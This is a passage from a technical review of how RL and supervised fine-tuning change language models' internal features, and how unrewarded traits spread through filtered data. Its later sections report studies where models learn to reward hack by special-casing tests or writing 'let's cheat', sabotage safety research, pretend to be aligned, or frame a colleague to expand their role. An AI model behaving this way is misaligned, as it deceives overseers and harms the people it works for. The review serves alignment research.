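|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.2 → 4.9 | 5.1 → 4.7 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.2 → 5.5 | 5.1 → 5.1 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.8 → 12.7 | 2.1 → −1.7 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.8 → 5.9 | 2.1 → −2.1 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.3 → 19.3 | 15.7 → 15.2 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 16.8 |

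DQN gained a little from four of the six pairings and lost heavily in one, while PPO gained from one. Halvagal and colleagues connect DQN's advantage to its features for symmetry. DQN's best transfer was from Space Invaders to Breakout, which are both symmetric from left to right. Its worst was from Space Invaders to Pong, which is symmetric from top to bottom. But the transfers between Breakout and Pong both helped slightly, even though those games also differ in orientation.

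Most of the gains are about as large as the variation between runs, and the two algorithms differ in many ways besides their features. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. They suggest training PPO with an added loss that encourages features for symmetry, which would show whether those features cause better transfer.

Longer training on the first game removed the benefit. After 200 million steps, its effect on the second game was neutral or negative for every agent. Halvagal and colleagues suspect that by then the networks had begun to lose their ability to learn. Features that look well organized for an agent's own task can therefore be a poor starting point for the next one, either because the first objective never required the information the next task needs or because the network can no longer learn it easily.

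## Language models: what filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change inside

Most of the game-playing agents described so far formed their features while learning a task. A language model already has many features when reward-based training begins, because it has learned to predict enormous amounts of text. Training on rewards could add new features or change how readily the model uses existing ones. Researchers have begun to study these effects by examining models' internals, mostly by comparing reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers.

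### Three differences in one comparison

Comparisons between RL and supervised fine-tuning often change several things at once. One is reward selection, which uses a correctness check to select which answers count in training. Another is the source of the answers, since an RL model trains on its own answers and a supervised model usually trains on answers from people or another model. RL algorithms such as GRPO also make answers less likely if they scored worse than others to the same question, while supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate. The table shows what differs in four possible comparisons.

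| Comparison | Reward selection | Source of answers | Push from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's correct answers and its incorrect ones | Differs | Same | None in either |
| Another model's correct answers and the model's own correct answers | Same | Differs | None in either |
| The model's own correct answers and GRPO | Same | Same | Differs |
| Another model's correct answers and GRPO | Same | Differs | Differs |

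The best-known studies of features make the comparison in the last row. Their results therefore say little about reward selection, which both sides use.

### Correct and incorrect answers

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compares two copies of Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter base model. One was fine-tuned on 19,000 correct answers from the reasoning model R1, and the other on 19,000 incorrect answers from R1 to the same questions. The copy trained on correct answers scored 5 to 10% higher across benchmarks. But the copy trained on incorrect answers still scored about 42% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, compared with 10% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. A long solution with a wrong final answer can still contain sound steps, checks and changes of approach. Much of the benefit evidently came from imitating how R1 reasons, and selecting for correctness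 added less.

Selection matters far more when a model trains on its own answers. If π is the model's probability of writing an answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its parameters, then

Σ π(answer)·∇log π(answer) = ∇ Σ π(answer) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A first training step on an unfiltered sample of the model's own answers therefore pushes it in no particular direction on average. Any consistent change comes from the filter.

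Researchers could therefore isolate the effect of reward selection by fine-tuning one copy of a model on its own correct answers and another on an equally large random sample of its own answers, then comparing the two copies' features. None of the feature-level studies described below did this.

### Whose answers the model learns from

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the source of the answers from the push of failures. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on science questions in four ways:

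- supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers from outside the model;
- SimPO, which uses the same fixed answers and also pushes the model away from incorrect answers by another model;
- 1–0 REINFORCE, which samples new answers from the model as it trains and learns only from the correct ones;
- GRPO, which also samples new answers and learns from successes and failures alike.

1–0 REINFORCE amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a fresh sample at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well each method preserved the model's performance on unrelated benchmarks while it learned the science questions. 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like supervised fine-tuning. The two methods that used the model's own answers, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, caused less forgetting, even though only GRPO also used failures.

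Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model's distribution of answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of attempts and by method B in 5%, and fails in the other 75%. Keeping only its correct answers gives 80% A and 20% B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of this distribution from the original is ln 4, or about 1.4. If a teacher's correct solutions all use method B, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0. The researchers proved that filtering gives the distribution closest to the original among those with only correct answers. They also proved that, under some conditions, RL with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent.

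To test whether this distance explains forgetting, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only on whether digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, which made many labellings equally correct. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Supervised training on the closest correct labelling caused less forgetting than RL. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

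These tests measure the model's outputs, so they do not show which features changed, but they make it plausible that training on self-generated data disturbs a model less than training on outside data. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study methods that keep collecting new answers but train on slightly old ones, as developers do when they fine-tune for a whole round on one batch of filtered samples.

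*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of training methods on mathematical reasoning across ten languages. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on problems in German, average accuracy was 31.8% before training, 46.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 66.8% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which uses filtered data, and 71.5% after GRPO.

However, the samples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning came from the model that GRPO had already trained. The 66.8% therefore measures how well a fresh copy of the model can learn from the RL-trained model's answers, not what filtering the original model's answers would achieve. The kept answers probably also differed in language from the supervised ones, because after RL on German problems, the model often mixed English into its answers to German questions or switched to English. Language alone is unlikely to explain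 the gap, since supervised fine-tuning on English solutions reached only 45.2%.

Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that a model fine-tuned on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the answers a model trains on matter more than the training algorithm.

### What failures add

The equation above also helps explain why 1–0 REINFORCE and GRPO behaved alike. When the model has just generated all the answers, raising the probability of the correct ones gives the same average update as lowering the probability of the incorrect ones.

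In practice, a model samples only a few answers to each question, so training on correct answers and training against incorrect ones have different effects. Training on a correct answer raises that answer's score and lowers the score of every other answer, including correct answers that were not sampled. Training against an incorrect answer lowers that answer's score and raises all the others. If no sampled answer is correct, only training against incorrect answers provides a signal.

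Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on successes alone or failures alone. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training on successes concentrated the models' probability on fewer answers, while training on failures preserved the variety of answers. A filter that discards failures could therefore narrow the range of approaches a model uses even while its accuracy on a single attempt improves. It is unknown whether the model also loses the features for the approaches it neglects, because pass@k measures only answers.

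The quality of the wrong answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes earlier work in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. It therefore trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Crosscoders on supervised and RL-trained models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the features of supervised and RL-trained models. They trained both kinds from the same base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised models imitated only those solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model that had correct final answers. The RL models were trained with GRPO and received a reward only for the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics test and two tests of general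 knowledge.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Shi and colleagues then fitted crosscoders to the middle layer of each trained model and its base model. For each feature, they divided the size of its decoder weights for the trained model by the sum of the sizes for both models. A ratio of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both, and a ratio near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the trained model.

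Most features had a ratio near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features with ratios above 0.8 and some with ratios near 0. A ratio near 0 suggests that the model had largely stopped using the feature. RL produced few features at either extreme. The same contrast appeared when a crosscoder was fitted to all three models at once, and when the experiment was repeated with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

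A feature can have a high ratio without being new. If it existed before training but its decoder weights are four times as large in the trained model, its ratio is exactly 0.8. The crosscoders also used a sparsity penalty that can make shared features look exclusive to one model. Both problems affect supervised fine-tuning and RL, so they cast more doubt on the count of new features than on the difference between the two methods.

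The cause of the difference is less clear. The supervised models learned from another model's answers, received no training signal from incorrect ones, and had a learning rate 50 times higher. Both methods used correctness to select or weight answers, so the result cannot show that reward selection preserves features. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment suggests that the source of the answers explains part of the difference.

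Shi and colleagues also listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model at different checkpoints during training. The supervised lists overlapped heavily from early on, while the RL lists had almost nothing in common until late in training, which the researchers interpret as a slow, continuing reorganization under RL. But they fitted a separate crosscoder at each checkpoint, and they note that separately trained crosscoders may learn quite different features. The ranking is also less stable when few features stand out, because small errors can decide which features make the top 50 if hundreds of RL features have ratios only slightly above 0.5.

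To find features that help RL generalize beyond mathematics, one study looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. Fifty features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B were consistently more active in the RL model across five general tests. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and test. Amplifying the features in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of their mistakes.

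Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. The interventions are only weak evidence for this, because they used questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. Almost any disturbance would correct some of the base model's answers and spoil some of the RL model's. On PIQA, which has two options per question, random guessing would correct half of the earlier mistakes, while amplifying the features corrected only about 30%. An equally strong change to random features would be a useful control.

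### Following the same features through training

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled the activations of a base model and all its RL checkpoints and trained a single sparse autoencoder for each layer they studied. They didn't have to match features between checkpoints, because each feature has a fixed direction throughout RL training and only its activity can change. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 600 steps on mathematics problems.

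The largest change in any single feature's activity was more than four times as great in layer 27, near the output, as in layer 6. About ten features accounted for most of the change in layer 27. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that grew weaker responded to things mentioned in the problem, units and connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

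The reward required a correct answer in a particular format, so Du and colleagues scored correctness and format separately. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations without any training.

| Share of answers (%) | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
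| Base model with added features | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Adding the features reproduced the whole improvement in this test. Most of that improvement was in how the answers were presented. In one example, the base model correctly got 7 but left out the required tags, while the RL model did nearly the same arithmetic and included them. The small differences in the middle column are well within the margin of error. Doubling the strength of the intervention reduced the score to zero.

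Longer training improved the model's answers as well as their format. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues attribute an earlier plateau to the falling learning rate, not to a limit on what the model could learn.

They also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these features from the RL model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Activating the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only 6 of the about 34 points gained through RL. These features stayed active while the RL model wrote a solution but faded in the base model. RL may therefore have changed how the model sustains a computation, which is not easy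 to reproduce by adding a fixed direction to the base model's activations.

The method could miss some new features. The autoencoder left about half the variance in the activations unexplained. The main measurements used the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, so they could easily miss features that matter only partway through a solution. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, training strengthened similar kinds of features, but tests of whether those features caused the change in behaviour were inconclusive.

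### Concept directions

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied features for concepts unrelated to the training task. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. For each of seven concepts, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with a user regardless of the facts), they collected pairs of opposite examples. Subtracting one side's average activations from the other's gives a vector whose direction represents the concept and whose length measures how far apart the two sides are in the model.

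Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions shortened this distance for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while GRPO left it mostly unchanged. Behaviour also changed more after supervised fine-tuning, with scores on 15 alignment measures moving by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 after GRPO. Across the seven concepts, the absolute correlation between the change in distance and the change in behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.95.

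A probe may still easily tell refusing from complying when their average activations are 13% closer together, so a shorter distance does not mean that a feature has disappeared. These results therefore concern the strength of existing features. They come from a single run for each combination of model, task and method, and correlation cannot show that the shorter distances caused the changes in behaviour.

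Elcock and colleagues tested one possible cause of the difference between the methods by adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. In two of the models, the strongest penalty roughly halved the drift in behaviour, from 4.7 to 2.3 points. It also moved the concept distances back towards their original values. Staying close to the original model therefore preserves some of its internal structure, even without self-generated answers or a training signal from failures. Elcock and colleagues' GRPO runs included a weak penalty of the same kind, but Shi and colleagues' runs had none, so RL can preserve features without one.

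### Moving a subspace or using it differently

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy and the tendency to get stuck repeating the same text. They selected a small set of neurons whose activity predicts each behaviour and found the few directions in which that activity mostly varies. They then measured how far training rotated the subspace formed by these directions, using an overlap score that is 1 if the subspace has not moved and 0 if it is perpendicular to the original.

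In Llama-3.1-8B, the average overlap with the original subspace was 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.939 after reward optimization. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised training tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, while reward optimization mostly changes how the model uses it. Applying reward optimization after supervised fine-tuning did not return the subspace to its original position.

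The reward optimization here was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO does not sample new answers during training, so this result is not evidence about on-policy data. It also seems at first to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SimPO, which also uses fixed pairs, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. One relevant difference is that DPO, unlike SimPO, measures each answer's probability relative to the original model, which encourages the trained model to stay close to the original.

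DPO also changed sycophancy much less. Wang and colleagues trained some models to be more sycophantic and others to be less so. On the two measures they report, the two groups ended 44 and 32 percentage points apart after supervised fine-tuning, but only 3 and 4 points apart after DPO. A method that hardly changes a behaviour would not be expected to change the features behind it much. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints at which both methods had changed the behaviour equally.

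### When activations look unchanged

Some evidence that training preserves features comes from comparing raw activations. Huang and colleagues projected the change in their models' last-layer activations onto two dimensions. Activations in the model trained by RL on German problems had moved least from those of the base model, and this model also did better across languages than the model trained on English problems. Rewarding it for answering in the language of the question increased the movement and lowered accuracy.

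Features can change a lot even when raw activations change little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on four separate tasks. Chopra then compared its activations before and after training, both directly and after passing them through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The table shows the cosine similarity for two of the tasks. A value of 1 means the direction is unchanged.

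| Task and layer | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, layer 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, layer 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics, layer 7 | 0.996 | 0.894 |
| School mathematics, layer 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |

Such a gap can arise when a large component that all inputs share dominates the raw activations. Suppose an activation is (10, 2, 0) before training and (10, 0, 2) afterwards, where the first number is the shared component and the others are two features. The cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96, even though one feature has replaced the other. Without the shared component, the similarity is 0.

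The autoencoder can also exaggerate a change. It sets a feature to zero when the feature's input falls below a threshold, so a tiny shift can switch off a feature that was only just active. Some of the drop in similarity could therefore reflect many small changes near the thresholds. The autoencoder also fits the original model better than the trained one, which could exaggerate the change further. Chopra tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether RL causes the same hidden changes.

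Chopra also found changes in features unrelated to the task. Of the ten disrupted features identified in layer 22 after training on sentence pairs, four concerned computer code. Ten features are too few for a reliable percentage, but fine-tuning evidently also changes features that a task doesn't need.

Shenfeld and colleagues give another reason to distrust raw similarity. In their digit experiment, the size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence explained 96%. Activations could change by the same amount with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method.

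Counting changed parameters can also mislead. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that RL changes only a small share of a model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern in their own models to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 has no effect. When they used a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the parameters.

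### New features or stronger ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) found that RL makes good solutions more likely without extending the range of problems a model can solve. *Spurious Rewards* (2026) found that even meaningless rewards can improve accuracy by bringing out behaviors learned in pretraining. *ProRL* (2025), however, reported that prolonged RL does extend the range of problems a model can solve.

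Du and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 school mathematics problems that the base model had got wrong and the RL model had got right, and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5% of its attempts succeeded, so most of these solutions were not rare.

Prompting results partly support the same conclusion. Showing the base model a few worked examples raised its score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that RL achieved without examples. Since a prompt cannot change a model's parameters, the base model must already have had the features to solve those problems. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. On that benchmark, RL either created new features or combined existing ones in ways that a few examples could not.

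Tests based on repeated attempts cannot show whether training has added new features. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, but it may only be using the same features more consistently. A new feature can also appear without a new ability. Shi and colleagues suggest that many of the features added by supervised fine-tuning reproduce the teacher's way of reasoning.

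For short RL runs on small models, the evidence suggests that training mainly strengthens the use of existing features. Shi and colleagues found few features specific to RL, and Du and colleagues reproduced most of the early gain by adding directions to the base model. Neither study measured rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own filtered answers. Since 1–0 REINFORCE changed the model's outputs about as little as GRPO did, one round of this fine-tuning should also create few features, but this remains a prediction.

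The models in these feature-level studies had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their training was brief by the standards of leading AI companies. Du and colleagues' longer run changed reasoning as well as format, so frontier training, which uses far more computation and more varied tasks, could produce changes that short runs do not. A direct test would need a feature that researchers know is missing at the start. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark for this purpose but report no results from it.

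## Unwanted features learned from rewarded data

A filter keeps or drops whole answers, so a model trained on the kept answers also learns whatever else they have in common. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and five of them pass a check. Four of the five passing answers are overconfident, and so is one of the five failing answers. Overconfident answers are then 50% of what the model wrote but 80% of what the filter keeps, although nobody rewarded overconfidence.

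The update rule for filtered behaviour cloning applies to traits as well as actions. Overconfident answers pass the filter 80% of the time and other answers 20%, so each round of filtering and training multiplies the odds of overconfidence by four. If those pass rates stay the same, the share of overconfident answers rises from 50% to 80% after one round, then to 94% and 98%.

One question is weak evidence that overconfidence is linked to passing. Even if the two were unrelated, at least four of the five passing answers would be overconfident about one time in ten. Over thousands of questions, such coincidences mostly cancel out, and the traits that spread are those correlated with passing. Overconfidence might be one of them because the judge favors a confident tone, or because the model sounds most confident when it uses a method it has learned well.

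The model in this example already writes overconfident answers half the time, so filtering only has to strengthen existing features. No published experiment appears to have tested overconfidence this way, but several have tested whether other unrewarded traits spread through filtered or rewarded data.

### Honest programs, suspicious reasoning

The closest test is *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), a study of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. When the system prompt urged it to do this if necessary, it cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed the remaining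 cheats with an automated judge and by hand, which left 146 examples.

They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these examples with the system prompt still in place, and another with the prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the copy that kept the prompt cheated less than before. The copy trained without the prompt cheated significantly more, almost as much as a model trained only on cheats. As a reader of the post pointed out, that last comparison is not quite fair, because the model trained on cheats had the encouraging prompt in its training data.

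The reasoning before each program probably causes the effect. Half of the kept reasoning passages mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The same examples also affected other OpenAI models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on them without the prompt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after this training, but still more than copies trained with the prompt.

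Reward selection cannot be the cause here, because the filter selected against cheating. The prompt led the model to talk about passing tests in its answers, and the filter left that talk in because it checked only the final program. The experiment measured behaviour, not features. It also lacked a copy of the model trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

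### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that contain no visible trace of it. For instance, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same model.

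The filter in this experiment checked format and was unrelated to reward, so the trait came from the content of the data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile in models whose parameters are public. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets how many independent directions it can use. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After LoRA training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

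The effect also depended on the prompt. The 50% figure is for a model with the same system prompt in training and testing, and it fell to 13% when the prompt was empty at test time. The default prompt identifies the model as Qwen. For the two animals tested this way, switching on the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else had very little effect. These interventions show where in the network the change is, but they do not identify a feature for liking wolves.

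Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Its methods are not public, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies there. Developers who fine-tune models on filtered answers face the greatest practical risk when they generate the answers under one prompt and train under another.

### Persona features

The best evidence about internal features comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

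In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each area. They trained control copies on correct answers to the same questions. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned.

They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity grew most, amplified each in the original model, and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better.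 The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other features concern sarcasm.

The autoencoder was trained on pretraining text, so its features probably existed before fine-tuning. On this account, a villainous character makes bad car advice more likely, so training strengthens the character, including its other habits. Two later papers support this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, and amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compared them with random directions, which is a stronger test than finding them in an already misaligned model.

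These feature measurements all concern the content of training data. To test the effect of reward, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in some runs and one that rewarded accurate answers in others. Rewarding inaccuracy led to broader misalignment, most strongly in a version of the model without safety training. Because the runs differed in the grader, this is good evidence that reward selection alone can spread traits the grader was not designed to reward. The researchers judged these runs by the models' answers and written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", and did not show that the same features had grown.

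Features may also give early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment tests still measured 0%. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The misalignment was also easy to reverse in this case. After training on insecure code, 35 training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

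### Rewarded cheating

Few graders openly reward bad advice. Developers are more likely to reward cheating by accident, because a cheat can pass the same tests as an honest solution. A team that included Lu Wang (2026) built Countdown-Code, a puzzle environment that scores passing the tests separately from solving the puzzle. They found that models can learn to cheat from fine-tuning data even when only a small fraction of the examples are cheats.

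In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told a model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks the company had used in its own training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Researchers elsewhere have since tried to reproduce this on open models, with mixed results, but they measured only behaviour.

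Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on tasks where they could cheat for reward. They repeated the training with the cheats disabled as a control, to isolate the effect of rewarding them. The overall misalignment score reached 8.6% when the prompt hinted at the cheats and 12.8% when training documents described them. Much of the 12.8% came from one test, in which the model works at a trading firm and can frame a colleague to expand its own role. One 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65% of attempts. The increase over the control was clear for a 32-billion-parameter model but less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose control had also become more misaligned.

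In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, five runs per condition, and a control environment with the loopholes closed. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many kinds of coding task and left the models to discover ways to cheat. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Both also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on tests of broader misalignment stayed near zero. When they added a prompt partway through training that called cheating "profoundly unsafe", the models kept cheating, but their misalignment scores still stayed near zero.

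The models themselves are probably not the explanation, since both became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code. Their training may have been too short. It may also have taught tricks too varied for any single character to explain, whereas a few fixed cheats might lead a model to represent itself as a cheater. Or the other studies may have linked cheats with bad character by describing them in advance.

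An experiment by Jose and Stastny makes that last idea more plausible. They trained a model on 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as favouring consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes matter. After learning to cheat, this model gave consequentialist answers much more often, but a model that learned to cheat without reading the documents did not. The reward was the same in both cases, so the trait that came with cheating depended on what the model had already learned to associate with it.

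### Explaining the behaviour in the prompt

If unwanted traits spread by association, a developer might weaken the association instead of removing the data. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leaving out that request when people use the model.

A calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a single adjustable score sets the model's probability of being overconfident. Training's average push on that score equals the share of overconfident answers in the data minus the model's current probability. In the ten-answer example, the push is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If an instruction to sound completely certain already raises the probability to 0.95, the push becomes 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, and training on the same answers makes the model slightly less overconfident. How far this carries over to ordinary prompts depends on how the model generalizes.

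The same calculation fits the experiment with GPT-4o-mini. With the encouraging prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time and the data contained no cheats, so training reduced cheating. Without the prompt, the model's reasoning would presumably have mentioned the tests less often than the reasoning in the data, so training increased that kind of reasoning.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four supervised settings. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model on programs that all cheated, it wrote more correct programs than before training with two of the four inoculation prompts. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, a base model did not follow the instructions,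 so the comparison was uninformative. Wording also mattered in a test of sycophancy, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Results in reinforcement learning are less consistent. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and some of their highest misalignment rates came from inoculated models. They ran each prompt only once and used a training penalty that they later suspected of reducing misalignment on its own, so their evidence is weaker than Jose and Stastny's.

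Inoculation is also a poor way to stop the cheating itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model generates its own training data under the prompt, and the models that Golechha and colleagues asked to cheat learned to do so fastest.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the explanation in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 versus 0.25 to 0.36. The documents evidently created a new association with cheating without undoing the existing one.

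### Misalignment that returns with a cue

The main objection to inoculation is that the model still learns the trait but ties it to a context. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models inoculated against insecure code behaved well by default but became misaligned when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told "You write insecure code".

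In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in other remedies. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to standard questions, with and without a cue that resembles the training data.

| Model | Training | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
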